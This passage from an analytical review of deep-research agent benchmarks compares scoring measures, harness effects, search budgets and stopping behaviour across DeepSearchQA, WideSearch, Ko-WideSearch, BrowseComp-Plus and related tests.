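If the agent had got all of those answers completely wrong, the gap would have been zero. GPT-5 Pro's gap was smaller, at 13.8 points, because fewer of its answers fell between the two extremes. Those answers had an average F1 of 0.67, almost the same as the other agent's.

The paper also reports that when Google's agent tried each question several times, its fully correct rate rose from 67.18% with one attempt to 74.51% with two, 81.72% with four and 85.71% with eight. The paper doesn't state how the final answer was chosen from the eight. Haas and Basu Mallick (2025), in *Build with Gemini Deep Research*, Google's launch announcement, call the measure pass@8, which usually means that a question counts as solved if any of the eight attempts is right. They also mention that the test covered only 200 of the 900 questions, which would explain why the rate for one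 attempt isn't exactly 66.09%.

Under that definition, 85.71% is the most that anyone could achieve by running the agent eight times and choosing one of the lists. A user can't expect to reach it, because picking out the correct list requires knowing the answer. A realistic method, such as taking the list that appears most often, would probably do worse.

The figures are more useful as evidence of how much the agent's results varied. All eight attempts failed on about 14% of the questions. That would almost never happen if every attempt at every question had a 67% chance of success, so some questions were consistently too hard for the agent or had a faulty answer key. On roughly another 19%, a typical single attempt failed but at least one of the eight found the complete list, so the agent could evidently answer those questions, but not reliably.

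### Why one model has several scores

Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the strongest models of its time, but in the paper it scored below Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much cheaper model. In February 2026, Perplexity released a new version of Deep Research that used Opus 4.5. This version scored 79.5% on DeepSearchQA, according to LatestLY's *Perplexity Deep Research Advanced Version Launched, Offers Accuracy and Higher Usage Limits*.

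Perplexity's software can explain only a small part of the difference. Çıtak (2026), in *Perplexity upgrades Deep Research tool with Claude Opus 4.5 integration*, reports that the product searches in several passes and checks sources against each other. But the comparison in LatestLY also lists Opus 4.5 itself at 76.1%, 3.4 points below Perplexity's product.

The rest is most likely due to the harness. Gupta and colleagues tested both research agents and standalone reasoning models, and they don't describe the tools Claude had. Half of Claude's answers contained no correct item, as you would expect from a model with little or no ability to search.

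Anthropic's tests of the next model support this explanation. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a search engine, a page reader and a way to process results with code. The harness condensed the model's history each time it reached 50,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) and let it use up to 10 million tokens on a question. With that set-up, Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 91.3%, and a single model update is unlikely to account for the 51-point gain.

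The measure may differ as well. LatestLY calls Perplexity's 79.5% "accuracy", which normally means the fully correct rate. If it does here, the comparable figure in the paper is 24.01%, and the gap is 55 points instead of 39.

Wizwand's *Deep Search Question Answering on Deep SearchQA*, a listing from March 2026, appears to mix F1 and accuracy. It places Gemini 3 Pro's 76.9, the F1 from the paper, next to 77.1 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which LatestLY calls accuracy. It also lists GPT-5 at 79, but in the paper that is the F1 of GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5 has 73.24.

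The later scores for Opus 4.5 weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Gupta and colleagues attribute the sharp drop at the bottom of their table to a "reasoning threshold", below which smaller or cheaper models follow entirely wrong paths. But Opus 4.5 was not a small model, and it did well once it had better software, so the drop may have had as much to do with tools as with reasoning ability.

Comparing two Google systems gives a fairer estimate of what a research harness adds. Haas and Basu Mallick state that Gemini Deep Research runs on Gemini 3 Pro, which Kaggle also tested alone. The agent's fully correct rate was 9.5 points higher than the model's, and its F1 was 5 points higher. Some of that gain may come from Google's special training of the agent.

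### Scores since the launch

Leading systems now score above 90% on F1, but scores published at different times may use different measures. Google's launch announcement gives 66.1% for Gemini Deep Research, which is the fully correct rate. In April 2026, *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) introduced a successor and charted its benchmark results. LLM Reference's *Gemini Deep Research Max Preview* gives the DeepSearchQA score in that chart as 93.3 and notes that Google didn't label the measure. The measure is probably F1. If so, the agent has improved by about 11 points since December, not by the 27-point difference between the two headline figures.

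Anthropic labels its scores as F1 in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, with the same set-up as Opus 4.6. For both models, it also tried having one copy delegate the research to other copies, which raised F1 by between one and two points.

Several other sources give figures for later models. The website All Things How compares Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, and LLM Stats lists results for six models as of June 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reviews the benchmark results that Anthropic shared for those two models. LLM Reference has a score for Kimi K3 from July. OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, ran its own tests in August and reports the results as "benchmark accuracy".

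| System | Score | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.2% (one agent), 91.1% (several) | F1 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% (one agent), 92.5% (several) | F1 | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.1% | F1 | All Things How |
| Gemini Deep Research Max | 93.3% | Probably F1 | LLM Reference |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | Probably F1 | LLM Stats |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.4% | Probably F1 | thezvi |
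| Claude Mythos 5 | 94.2% | Probably F1 | thezvi |
| Kimi K3 | 95.0% | F1 | LLM Reference |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.0% | Probably fully correct rate | OpenRouter |

OpenRouter's "accuracy" in the last row is probably the fully correct rate, so the row doesn't show that Opus 5 is worse than the older Opus 4.8. An agent that got 77% of its answers exactly right and averaged an F1 of 75% on the others would have an overall F1 of 94%. OpenRouter also used its own harness, with a choice of search engines and a limit on the number of searches.

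LLM Stats may have the same problem. It gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 0.830, ten points below Opus 4.8, but if one figure is a fully correct rate and the other is F1, the two models could be about equally good.

Small differences among the top scores mean little. With 900 questions, an F1 of 94% has a margin of up to 1.6 points either way, so the 0.2-point difference between the two Mythos models could easily be chance. Even the 2.2-point drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 might be partly chance. Anthropic warns that each result in its comparison of settings for Opus 4.6 comes from a single run.

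Comparisons between companies are also weakened by each company's tendency to test its own system at its best. For its charts, Anthropic ran Claude with its preferred tools and took the scores for Gemini and GPT models from Kaggle. The Decoder's *google launches deep research and deep research max agents* similarly criticizes Google's April chart for comparing Google's research agent with OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4, although OpenAI has a separate research agent and a stronger search model, GPT-5.4 Pro.

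DeepSearchQA may be losing its value for ranking the best models, since their scores are only five or six points below perfect. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on two other web research tests but none on DeepSearchQA.

### Changing pages and public answers

Gupta and colleagues call their reliance on unchanging pages a "static web assumption" and admit that people have to review the questions from time to time. The NVIDIA question, for example, uses historical figures from Macrotrends and Worldometer. Either site could take its figures down or revise them, and an agent that correctly copied the revised figures could lose marks.

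Fixed dates also exclude questions about how things stand today, which are a common kind of research. Gupta and colleagues suggest that future versions could include questions with changing answers, such as the current members of a UK parliamentary committee. Someone would then have to keep the answer key up to date.

Agents could also find the answer key itself, because Google published it with the questions on the open web. Anthropic took precautions against this on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. It blocked certain websites, used a model to check the search records for leaked answers, and marked confirmed cases as wrong. Anthropic doesn't mention any such precautions in its account of the DeepSearchQA runs for Opus 4.6. A high score on a public benchmark is more convincing when the testers have checked for leaked answers, though the omission isn't evidence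 that Claude found the key.

### How far it tests the stopping decision

Gupta and colleagues call stopping perhaps the most critical ability that DeepSearchQA tests. They motivate the benchmark with two open questions, about mRNA vaccine trials and semiconductor companies. But in ten of the 13 questions that they print as hard examples, typical tasks or failures, anyone could list the candidates before starting, such as US states, EU countries or eight named games consoles. The other three become closed once the agent has a particular list or set of documents: Amtrak's stations, the catalogue of a library's botanical papers, or 50 uploaded legal files.

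Many of the other published questions have the same form, though thirteen examples aren't a random sample of the 900. Even when the candidates are harder to list, the question often specifies where to look. For instance, an agent has to use the music database Discogs to find the tracks that Dizzy Gillespie wrote on his shellac records with John Coltrane. Other questions specify how many items to find, such as the five English hospital trusts below a certain size with the lowest breastfeeding rates. An agent can answer all of these well by working carefully through a list, without ever having to decide whether an unbounded search has gone on long enough.

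Agents can still stop too early on a closed question. In one case, Google's agent had to find which EU country outside the Mediterranean moved the least freight, counting only countries that used all five types of transport. It identified the right group of countries but couldn't find the exact tonnages, so it estimated them and ranked the countries wrongly. Gupta and colleagues call this an estimation error, but the agent also chose to answer without the evidence it needed. GPT-5 Pro did the same when it gave up on the airport spreadsheet.

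Gupta and colleagues use the label "stopping criterion failure" only for GPT-5 Pro's badly filtered list of botanists. The label seems to come from a broad idea of stopping. If an agent finds every correct item but also adds a wrong one, they count that as a failure to recognise that the search was complete. But an agent can misjudge a candidate as easily early in its search as late, so extra items are poor evidence that it searched for too long.

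The benchmark penalises early stopping, because every missing item lowers recall, but it is hard to separate items missed this way from items missed for other reasons. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the agent as a black box, and they don't report how many searches any system made or why it stopped. Haas and Basu Mallick write that Google's agent did significantly better when it could make more searches and take more reasoning steps, but they give no figures. Such a gain would be evidence that the agent still had items left to find when it answered under its normal settings. To attribute the missing items to a poor stopping decision, researchers would also need to know whether the agent chose to stop or had reached its limit.

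## Benchmarks that ask for whole tables and collections

The answers in DeepSearchQA are plain lists. Many research tasks also need details about each item, as when an analyst wants every company in an industry along with its revenue and growth. In August 2025, ByteDance released WideSearch, a benchmark of 200 such tasks. Agents submit their answers as tables, so graders can check both whether an agent found the right items and whether it filled in their details correctly.

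### How WideSearch works

Each WideSearch task combines a question with a fixed set of column headings. In one task, the agent has to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The answer key has 533 rows and 2,665 cells.

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WideSearch*, describe collecting whole tables of information as tedious rather than difficult. They based the tasks on real users' queries, wrote half in English and half in Chinese, and dropped any that a model could answer completely from memory. They also dropped tasks that a person finished in under 10 minutes or with fewer than 10 web pages. The answer keys average 939 cells for the English tasks and 2,001 for the Chinese ones.

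Like most of DeepSearchQA's published examples, most questions printed in the paper have a closed list of candidates, such as the Ivy League universities, the countries of sub-Saharan Africa or the US national parks.

The grading program gives zero to any response that isn't a readable table with the right headings. It then matches the agent's rows to the rows in the answer key using whatever identifies each row, such as the date for the concerts. Within matched rows, it compares cells by rules that depend on the column. The tour and country must match exactly, while a model judge decides whether two names refer to the same city or venue. Wong and colleagues found that this grading agreed with human graders about 98% of the time.

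WideSearch gives each agent three scores. The success rate is the share of tables that are fully correct, so a single wrong, missing or extra cell makes a table fail. Row F1 scores whole rows, counting a row as correct only if all its cells are. Item F1 scores individual cells.

Suppose a key has ten concerts, and an agent submits nine of them with one venue wrong. Eight of its rows are correct, and so are 44 of its 45 cells:

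Row F1 = 2 × 8 / (9 + 10) = 0.842

Item F1 = 2 × 44 / (45 + 50) = 0.926

If the agent had got a date wrong instead of a venue, row F1 would be the same but item F1 would fall to 0.842. The program couldn't match that row to the key, so it would count all five cells as wrong.

### The first results

Wong and colleagues tested six models, both as single agents and as teams in which a main agent divided the task among copies of itself. OpenAI's o3, working as a team, had the highest success rate at 5.1%, with a row F1 of 37.8% and an item F1 of 57.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest item F1, at 62.2%. They left out dedicated research products, which tended to write long reports with several tables instead of the one required table.

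Every system had lower recall than precision, so the agents' tables missed more correct cells than they included wrong ones. For the o3 team, 67.2% of submitted cells were correct on average, but these covered only 54.5% of the cells in the answer key.

Early stopping may be part of the reason. As a single agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about seven searches and opened fewer than two pages per task. But ByteDance's own model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, made 22 searches and had the same row F1, 30.0%, so the number of searches alone doesn't explain the scores. Wong and colleagues also blame incomplete search plans.

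People who worked alone also found the tasks hard. Ten people did two tasks each, using any tools they liked, including AI assistants, and worked until they felt confident that their answers were complete. Only four of the 20 tables (20%) were perfect, though with so few tasks the true success rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Row F1 was 69.2% and item F1 was 82.4%. The other 16 tables contained an error or a gap when their makers felt ready to stop, which suggests that a person's confidence is a poor guide to whether a large table is finished.

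In a separate study of how much effort the tasks take, 30 people worked on 100 of them, two to a task. Wong and colleagues used data from the more accurate of each pair, who on average spent 2.33 hours and consulted 44 web pages per task. The 20% success rate comes from different people and a different selection of tasks, so these figures don't measure the effort behind it.

### Why perfect tables are rare

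Success rates are low partly because the tables are so large. If each cell has probability p of being right, independently of the others, a table with n cells is perfect with probability pⁿ. For 1,000 cells that are each right with probability 0.999, that is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37

The chance of a perfect table falls quickly as tables grow:

| Cells in the table | 99% chance per cell | 99.9% chance per cell | 99.99% chance per cell |
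|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 2,665 (the concerts) | Almost zero | 7% | 77% |

An agent that gets 99.9% of cells right would produce a perfect concert table about one time in 14, although most users would be very happy with its work. To produce a perfect table half the time, it would need to make no more than about one error per 3,800 cells.

In practice, errors cluster, so perfect tables are more common than the formula predicts. An agent that finds an accurate table on a single page may copy every cell correctly, while one that misunderstands a heading may get a whole column wrong. For example, one in five of the tables people made was perfect. If each cell had independently had an 82.4% chance of being right, even a 50-cell table would have been perfect only once in about 16,000 attempts.

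Repeated attempts help an agent get individual cells right much more than whole tables. Wong and colleagues ran Moonshot's Kimi K2 on each task 128 times and took the best result. Item F1 rose from 54% for a typical attempt to nearly 80%, but for more than 80% of the tasks, none of the 128 tables was perfect. The agent could evidently find most of the facts but not get them all into one table without a mistake.

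### Results in 2026

Scores have risen a great deal since then. OpenRouter found in August 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol reached an item F1 of 84.0% with Perplexity's search engine and a 25-turn limit. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report*, published with a new model in November 2026, lists WideSearch scores from 77.2% to 86.3% for six models, and these are probably item F1 scores. The best agents are therefore about level with the people who worked alone, although those people did only 20 of the 200 tasks.

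A system with an item F1 of 86% could produce many perfect tables or hardly any. *Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a success rate of 38.5% in April, with a row F1 of 63.5% and an item F1 of 80.1%. The system uses two inexpensive models. GPT-5 mini divides the task into parts of 10 to 20 items, and up to ten copies of Gemini 3 Flash research the parts at the same time. The copies post their findings in a shared document, so each can see what the others have found and where gaps remain.

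Web2BigTable's mistakes were concentrated in certain tables. Perfect tables have an item F1 of 100%, so the other 61.5% of its tables must have averaged about 68%, compared with 78% for the people's imperfect tables. Web2BigTable produced perfect tables more often than those people did, but its imperfect tables would need more repair.

Much of Web2BigTable's success came from practice. Before the test, the system worked on 20 practice queries with known answers and wrote instructions for dividing up similar tasks. Without those instructions, its success rate was 7.0%. Huang and colleagues made the practice queries by changing details of benchmark tasks, such as the years or the number of items. The queries therefore closely resembled the test questions, and the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

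The harness also affects scores a great deal. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *WEB$HELL*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna in four harnesses and got item F1 scores from 66.0% to 78.2%. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the six models in the Sage report. The highest score came from their own harness, which stores each web page as labelled parts that the agent can search and return to. The harness with the lowest score used the most turns per question, averaged over WideSearch and another search benchmark.

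Agents also need to open pages. *Fetch-then-Explore* (2026) tested agents that could read only the snippets in search results. They made 39 to 88 queries per task, compared with 20 to 62 for agents that could open pages, but their row F1 was only 23% to 43%. The extra searches didn't make up for the details missing from the snippets.

| System | Success rate | Row F1 | Item F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
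| o3, several agents (2025) | 5.1% | 37.8% | 57.3% |
| People working alone (2025, 20 tasks) | 20.0% | 69.2% | 82.4% |
| Web2BigTable (April 2026) | 38.5% | 63.5% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Perplexity search (August 2026) | – | – | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, WEB$HELL (October 2026) | – | – | 78.2% |
| Highest score in the Sage report (November 2026) | – | – | 86.3% (probably item F1) |

### Hiding the subject of the table

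WideSearch questions usually name their subject. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba made the subject harder to identify in *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 220 questions from October 2025. For 85 questions, they took a puzzle with a single answer, from BrowseComp or a similar test, and asked for a table about that answer. For the other 135, they took a WideSearch task and replaced a name in it with a puzzle.

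In one question, the clues describe a Chinese athlete who was the first men's singles Olympic champion under his sport's new rules. The agent must identify him as the badminton player Lin Dan, then list his matches from 2010 to 2020 with the tournament, opponent and score. Lan and colleagues count an average of 4.21 search steps to identify a question's subject, compared with 1.24 in WideSearch.

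Because of the extra reasoning, one early mistake can invalidate everything after it. An agent that chose the wrong badminton player and compiled a flawless record of his matches would have a row F1 of zero. Lan and colleagues therefore also report how often an agent identified the right subject, which separates this mistake from poor data collection.

The best agents had an average success rate of 2.39% over four runs, and most systems were close to zero. Comparing this with WideSearch's 5.1% doesn't isolate the effect of the puzzles, because the questions, models and harnesses also differ. A better comparison would give the same agent both versions of the 135 converted tasks.

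The other scores suggest that filling in the tables was harder than solving the puzzles. Without search tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right subject 74% of the time, but its row F1 was only 15.4%. Even if every correct row came from tables where it had the right subject, its row F1 on those tables averaged only about 21%. Search tools raised models' success at identifying the subject by as much as 16 points, but models often filled in the tables less accurately with the tools than from memory.

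### Separating rows from cells

A year after WideSearch, agents could often find nearly all the right rows but still got many of the details wrong. The clearest evidence comes from a Korean benchmark released in June 2026. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested twenty models as agents on 228 tables, covering subjects such as television seasons, royal dynasties and elections. All the agents had the same search tools and the same limit of 30 rounds of tool use. An automated process built the tables and used a second agent to check that each list was complete.

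Jeong scores the rows an agent found separately from the details it filled in. Unfortunately, the three table benchmarks use the same names for different scores:

| What the score measures | WideSearch | DeepWideSearch | Ko-WideSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right rows | – | Column F1 | Item F1 |
| Details within the rows found | – | – | Column F1 |
| All cells | Item F1 | Item F1 | – |
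| Completely correct rows | Row F1 | Row F1 | Row F1 |
| Completely correct tables | Success rate | Success rate | Table success |

GPT-5.5 had an item F1 of 92.8% by Jeong's definition, so it found nearly all the right rows. But its row F1 was only 53.7%, and 19.3% of its tables were perfect. The 92.8% isn't comparable with WideSearch's item F1, which also counts the details in each row. In the earlier example of nine concerts with one wrong venue, item F1 would be 94.7% by Jeong's definition and 92.6% by WideSearch's.

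A breakdown of Claude Opus 4.7's results shows the same pattern. It got the set of rows substantially wrong on 18% of tasks, got the rows essentially right but at least one detail wrong on 66%, and was perfect on the remaining 16%. Strict matching explains only a little of this. When Jeong had a model judge reconsider cells that might have been correct but worded differently, row F1 rose by 0.8 to 4.9 points for the nine agents he lists.

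Jeong varied the difficulty by changing the number of columns and whether each row needed two labels to identify it. For example, one task covers the winners of two local elections in each of 17 provinces, which makes 34 rows. The winners are on the results page, but the agent has to look up their ages elsewhere.

| Level | Tables | Median columns | Tables in grid form | GPT-5.5 row F1 | GPT-5.4-mini row F1 |
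|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 116 | 3 | 0% | 58.9% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 67 | 5 | 30% | – | – |
| Hard | 45 | 7 | 100% | 48.1% | 18.8% |

Agents found the rows about as well at every level, so the drop in row F1 comes from the details. More columns would lower row F1 even if each cell were no harder to fill in. GPT-5.5 got about 74% of the details right in the rows it found. At that rate, if errors were independent, a row with two details would be fully correct 55% of the time, and a row with five only 23%. GPT-5.5's actual drop was much smaller, perhaps because two thirds of the hard tables are about sports seasons, whose details often appear together on one page.

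The number of rows made little difference to row F1, which averaged 35.4% for tables of 8 to 15 rows and 35.0% for those with more than 30. However, the longest of these tables has only 46 rows, compared with 533 in the concert table.

Finding rows and filling in details also involve different stopping decisions. An agent can see which cells are still blank in the rows it has found, but the table doesn't show whether any rows are missing. The agents found rows easily in Ko-WideSearch largely because the sets are closed and most have a page that lists their members.

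Separate scores for rows and cells, like recall, don't show what caused an error. A low score for finding rows can also come from a formatting failure. Solar-Open-2-preview, a model from Jeong's own company, Upstage, often searched at length and then wrote its findings as prose, so the grading program couldn't read them as a table.

### Did more searching help?

Jeong concludes that neither more searching nor more spending closes the gap between finding rows and completing them. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B and Solar-Open-2-preview searched most, with 66 and 57 tool calls per table, but their row F1 scores were only 16.2% and 24.4%. The two top-ranked models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made 33 and 26 calls.

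This evidence is weaker than it looks, because both heavy searchers often failed to return a readable table. Qwen returned one on only 39% of tasks. If its other answers all scored zero, the tables it returned had an average row F1 of about 42%, the same as GPT-5.4's overall score. Those may have been the easier tasks, but Qwen's low score is still due at least as much to its failure to return tables as to what its searches found.

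The comparison is also between different models, and weaker ones may search more because they are struggling. Their results can't show whether GPT-5.5 would have done better with 60 calls than with 33. GPT-5.5 cost about $0.87 per table for a row F1 score of 53.7%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost about $0.23 for 45.0%, but these figures also don't show how either model would do with a larger budget.

### Collecting every relevant paper

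Agents do much worse when nobody has published the list they need. AutoResearchBench, from April 2026, includes 400 questions that require finding every computer science paper that meets certain conditions. For one question, the agent must find papers from 2022 to 2025 that use language models for socially sensitive tasks, such as detecting political bias. The papers must also use little or no extra training, compare the results with strong alternatives that aren't language models, and test whether the method works in other settings. An agent often can't tell from a title or abstract whether a paper qualifies.

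The answer keys contain between 2 and 34 papers, with an average of 9.23. Agents search a fixed collection of more than three million papers, but they don't know how many qualify. Xiong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchBench*, score them by intersection over union, which is the number of correct papers submitted divided by the number of different papers in the submission and the key together. In the notation used for F1, that is

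c / (s + g − c)

This measure is stricter than F1. An agent that submits 8 papers, all correct, when the key has 10 gets 0.80 instead of 0.889.

The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 9.31%, which corresponds to an average F1 of at most 17%. On a sample of 100 questions, it scored zero on 31 and never reached 30%. Its average fell to 7.37% when it used a general web search engine instead of a search tool for academic papers, and the other three models in that comparison also did worse.

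Disagreement over borderline papers, such as whether an alternative method is "strong", may explain part of these low scores. Xiong and colleagues had three models vote on candidate papers and experts check samples of those that passed. They repeated the process for any question where fewer than 75% of the checked papers qualified. But even if a quarter of the papers in an answer key didn't belong there, an agent that submitted exactly the other three quarters would score 75%, so errors on that scale can't account for a score of 9%.

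Running an agent repeatedly didn't help much. When agents attempted each question 16 times and only the best attempt counted, the highest average was 12.7%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to miss the same papers each time. If so, the overlap between two runs would make the agent's list look more complete than it is.

The paper also reports that GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro stopped too early, after about four turns, while Claude Opus 4.6 ran for 27 turns and collected papers that didn't qualify. Yet GPT-5.4 scored 8.12% and Seed-2.0-Pro 7.87%, compared with 6.56% for Opus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with fewer than five turns. GPT-5.4 very probably missed papers by stopping so soon, but we can't tell how many from these scores.

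## Experiments that control the search tool or the reasons to stop

Agents that stop after different numbers of searches usually differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from their scores how much any of them lost by stopping. To isolate the effect of one factor, researchers have run the same model with different search engines, budgets or reasons to stop, and some have deliberately broken the search tool.

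### Changing the search engine

BrowseComp-Plus (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) takes questions from BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of hard-to-find facts, and replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. A team based mainly at the University of Waterloo released it in August 2025. The team gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and had it look for pages that supported every clue. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking whether those pages were enough to answer the question, and 830 of the 1,266 questions passed. The collection also includes pages that turn up in searches on the same subjects but don't contain the evidence.

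There are about six evidence documents per question. Since the team knows which they are, it can measure how much of the evidence an agent's searches returned, and not only whether the answer was right. It can also swap the search engine. The experiments compared BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model that matches texts by meaning:

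| Model | Search engine | Accuracy | Searches per question | Evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | 26.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9% | 23.2 | 61.7% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 70.1% | 21.7 | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | BM25 | 15.5% | 11.2 | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 36.1% | 10.2 | 50.8% |

With the better engine, both models found much more of the evidence in slightly fewer searches. The number of searches depends on what each search returns, so it is a poor measure of how thorough an agent was.

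To simulate a perfect search, Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1, an older model, all the evidence documents for each question. It answered 93.5% correctly, compared with 35.4% when it had to search with the better engine. Most of its failures therefore came from not having the right pages, but the cause could be the engine, the model's queries or its decision to stop.

BM25 does much better in newer experiments. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, adjusted its settings for long documents and let agents page through up to 1,000 results per search, whereas the original harness showed only the top five. GPT-5 with BM25 then reached 74.6%, slightly above the 73.0% they calculated for the original runs with the Qwen engine after regrading those runs with their own model judge. GPT-5.5 with BM25 reached 83.1%. So the first experiment measured the 14-point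 gap between the two engines in one particular harness, and a different harness could close it.

Hsu and colleagues also logged what happened to the evidence at each stage. For GPT-5.5, 94.7% of the evidence documents appeared in the search results, but the agent looked at excerpts from only 73.6% and opened or cited 58.9%. About a fifth of the evidence was therefore in result lists that the agent didn't page through far enough. An agent may not need every document to answer, but this kind of log can distinguish pages the engine failed to return from pages the agent failed to look at.

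The runs provide less evidence about stopping because the harness limited each question to five minutes. After three and a half minutes, it blocked the search tools and prompted the agent to answer.

Search engines designed for agents can also shorten the search. *AgentIR* (2026) tested one that reads the agent's reasoning along with its query, which can clarify a vague query. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent scored 66.3% with this engine, 17.6 points more than with the model the engine was built from. The agent made 25.9 searches per question with it and 32.9 with BM25.

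The choice of harness may matter more as the collection grows. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) built a harness that searches long passages but shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each. It was more accurate than two other harnesses given the same model and documents, and this held for all three models on all three collections. With GPT-5.4, its lead over the next-best harness was 3.5 percentage points on the original 100,000 documents and 12.3 on a collection of 553 million. However, the test on the largest collection had only 57 questions, so the 12.3-point lead amounts to seven questions.

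### Do results from stored pages carry over?

A fixed collection of pages is useful only if agents behave on it much as they do on the live web. FutureSearch, a company that builds research agents, addressed this in 2025 with Deep Research Bench. It has 89 tasks of eight types, from finding a single number to compiling a dataset, with answers that people worked out by hand. Agents search a large store of saved web pages called RetroSearch. Agents did about as well there as on the live web, so FutureSearch can test new models on the same pages months later.

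With 89 tasks, though, a pass-or-fail score near 50% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, and each task type has only about 11. The comparison can rule out a large difference between stored and live pages, but not a moderate one.

The DR Tulu 2 experiments suggest the same for training, since agents trained on stored pages did as well on the live web as agents trained there. BrowseComp-Plus offers a rougher check. On its questions, GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's live search, between its scores with the two search engines on stored pages. The stored pages were therefore neither clearly easier nor clearly harder than the live web, and the choice of search engine made more difference.

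### Changing the search budget

The simplest way to find out whether an agent needed more searches is to allow it more. OpenRouter, which sells access to the models and search engines it compared, tried this in August 2026 with budgets of 1, 5 and 25 turns. The agents could read only excerpts from search results, not whole pages.

The table gives results for questions with complete lists, from OpenRouter's DeepSearchQA runs, and for questions with a single answer, from OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* (2026). A list counted only if it was fully correct. All the runs used Perplexity's search engine:

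| Model | Questions | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | DeepSearchQA | 38.9% | 64.7% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSearchQA | 45.1% | 59.8% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | BrowseComp | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | BrowseComp | 46.3% | 65.2% | 82.4% |

With another search engine, Parallel, Claude Opus 5's score on DeepSearchQA rose from 34.8% to 58.0% and then 77.0% as its turn budget increased. The agent could therefore answer many of the questions it had failed with five turns when it had more turns to search.

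The turn budget also affects which model scores higher. On BrowseComp, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about ten points above Claude Opus 5 with one turn and almost seven points below it with 25 turns.

The later turns produced far fewer complete lists per dollar. With Claude Opus 5 and Perplexity on DeepSearchQA, going from one turn to five added $0.35 per question and produced about 26 more complete lists per 100 questions, or roughly $1.35 for each additional list. Going from five turns to 25 added another $1.25 per question and produced about 12 more complete lists per 100 questions, at over $10 each.

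Claude Opus 5 gained less from the last 20 turns on DeepSearchQA than on BrowseComp. One possible reason is that one missing or extra item makes a whole list fail, so an agent can use the turns to find most of the missing items and still get no credit. Errors in the answer keys would have a similar effect. OpenRouter also ran from about 100 to more than 1,200 questions depending on the setting, so small differences could come from the choice of questions.

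These runs don't show how often an agent stopped too soon with 25 turns available, because the scores don't include how many turns it used. In one failure that OpenRouter describes, an agent had to find which universities appeared in three rankings published by the company QS. It submitted Harvard and Yale with 55% confidence and missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford. It had never searched separately for one of the three rankings, and a larger budget would have helped only if it had noticed that gap.

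### Breaking the search tool

Budget experiments vary how long an agent can search. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) investigates what makes an agent stop within a fixed budget. The researchers gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned nothing useful and recorded each agent's judgment of the results separately from its next action.

The questions come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two facts. Each question has its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts. An agent can take up to eight actions, including its answer, and gets no credit if it uses them all without answering. To simulate a failure, the researchers replaced a search result with an unrelated paragraph.

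The tool followed one of six patterns of failure. In one, it works throughout, and in another it never works. In three others, it fails for the first one, two or three results and then recovers, so an agent that gave up at the first bad result would miss the answer. In the last, it works for two results and fails from the third onward. Neither always leaving nor always staying does well on all six patterns.

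To find out whether an agent judged its last result useful or useless, Zhang and colleagues added that question to a copy of the conversation so far, then discarded the copy. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it couldn't influence the agent's next action.

When a tool failed permanently, every model whose judgments were recorded called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. The models also mostly recognised useful paragraphs, although Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and kept searching on the rest until they ran out of actions.

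Stopping would often have helped, because the models could answer some questions from memory. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row. It answered only one of these questions on its own, but got 114 (40%) right when the researchers forced it to answer at that point.

The agents may have expected the next search to work. To check, Zhang and colleagues asked, again on a discarded copy, how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued and if it answered immediately. The models' estimates were wrong in different directions, and the models didn't act on them. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering.

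### Comparing agents at the same step

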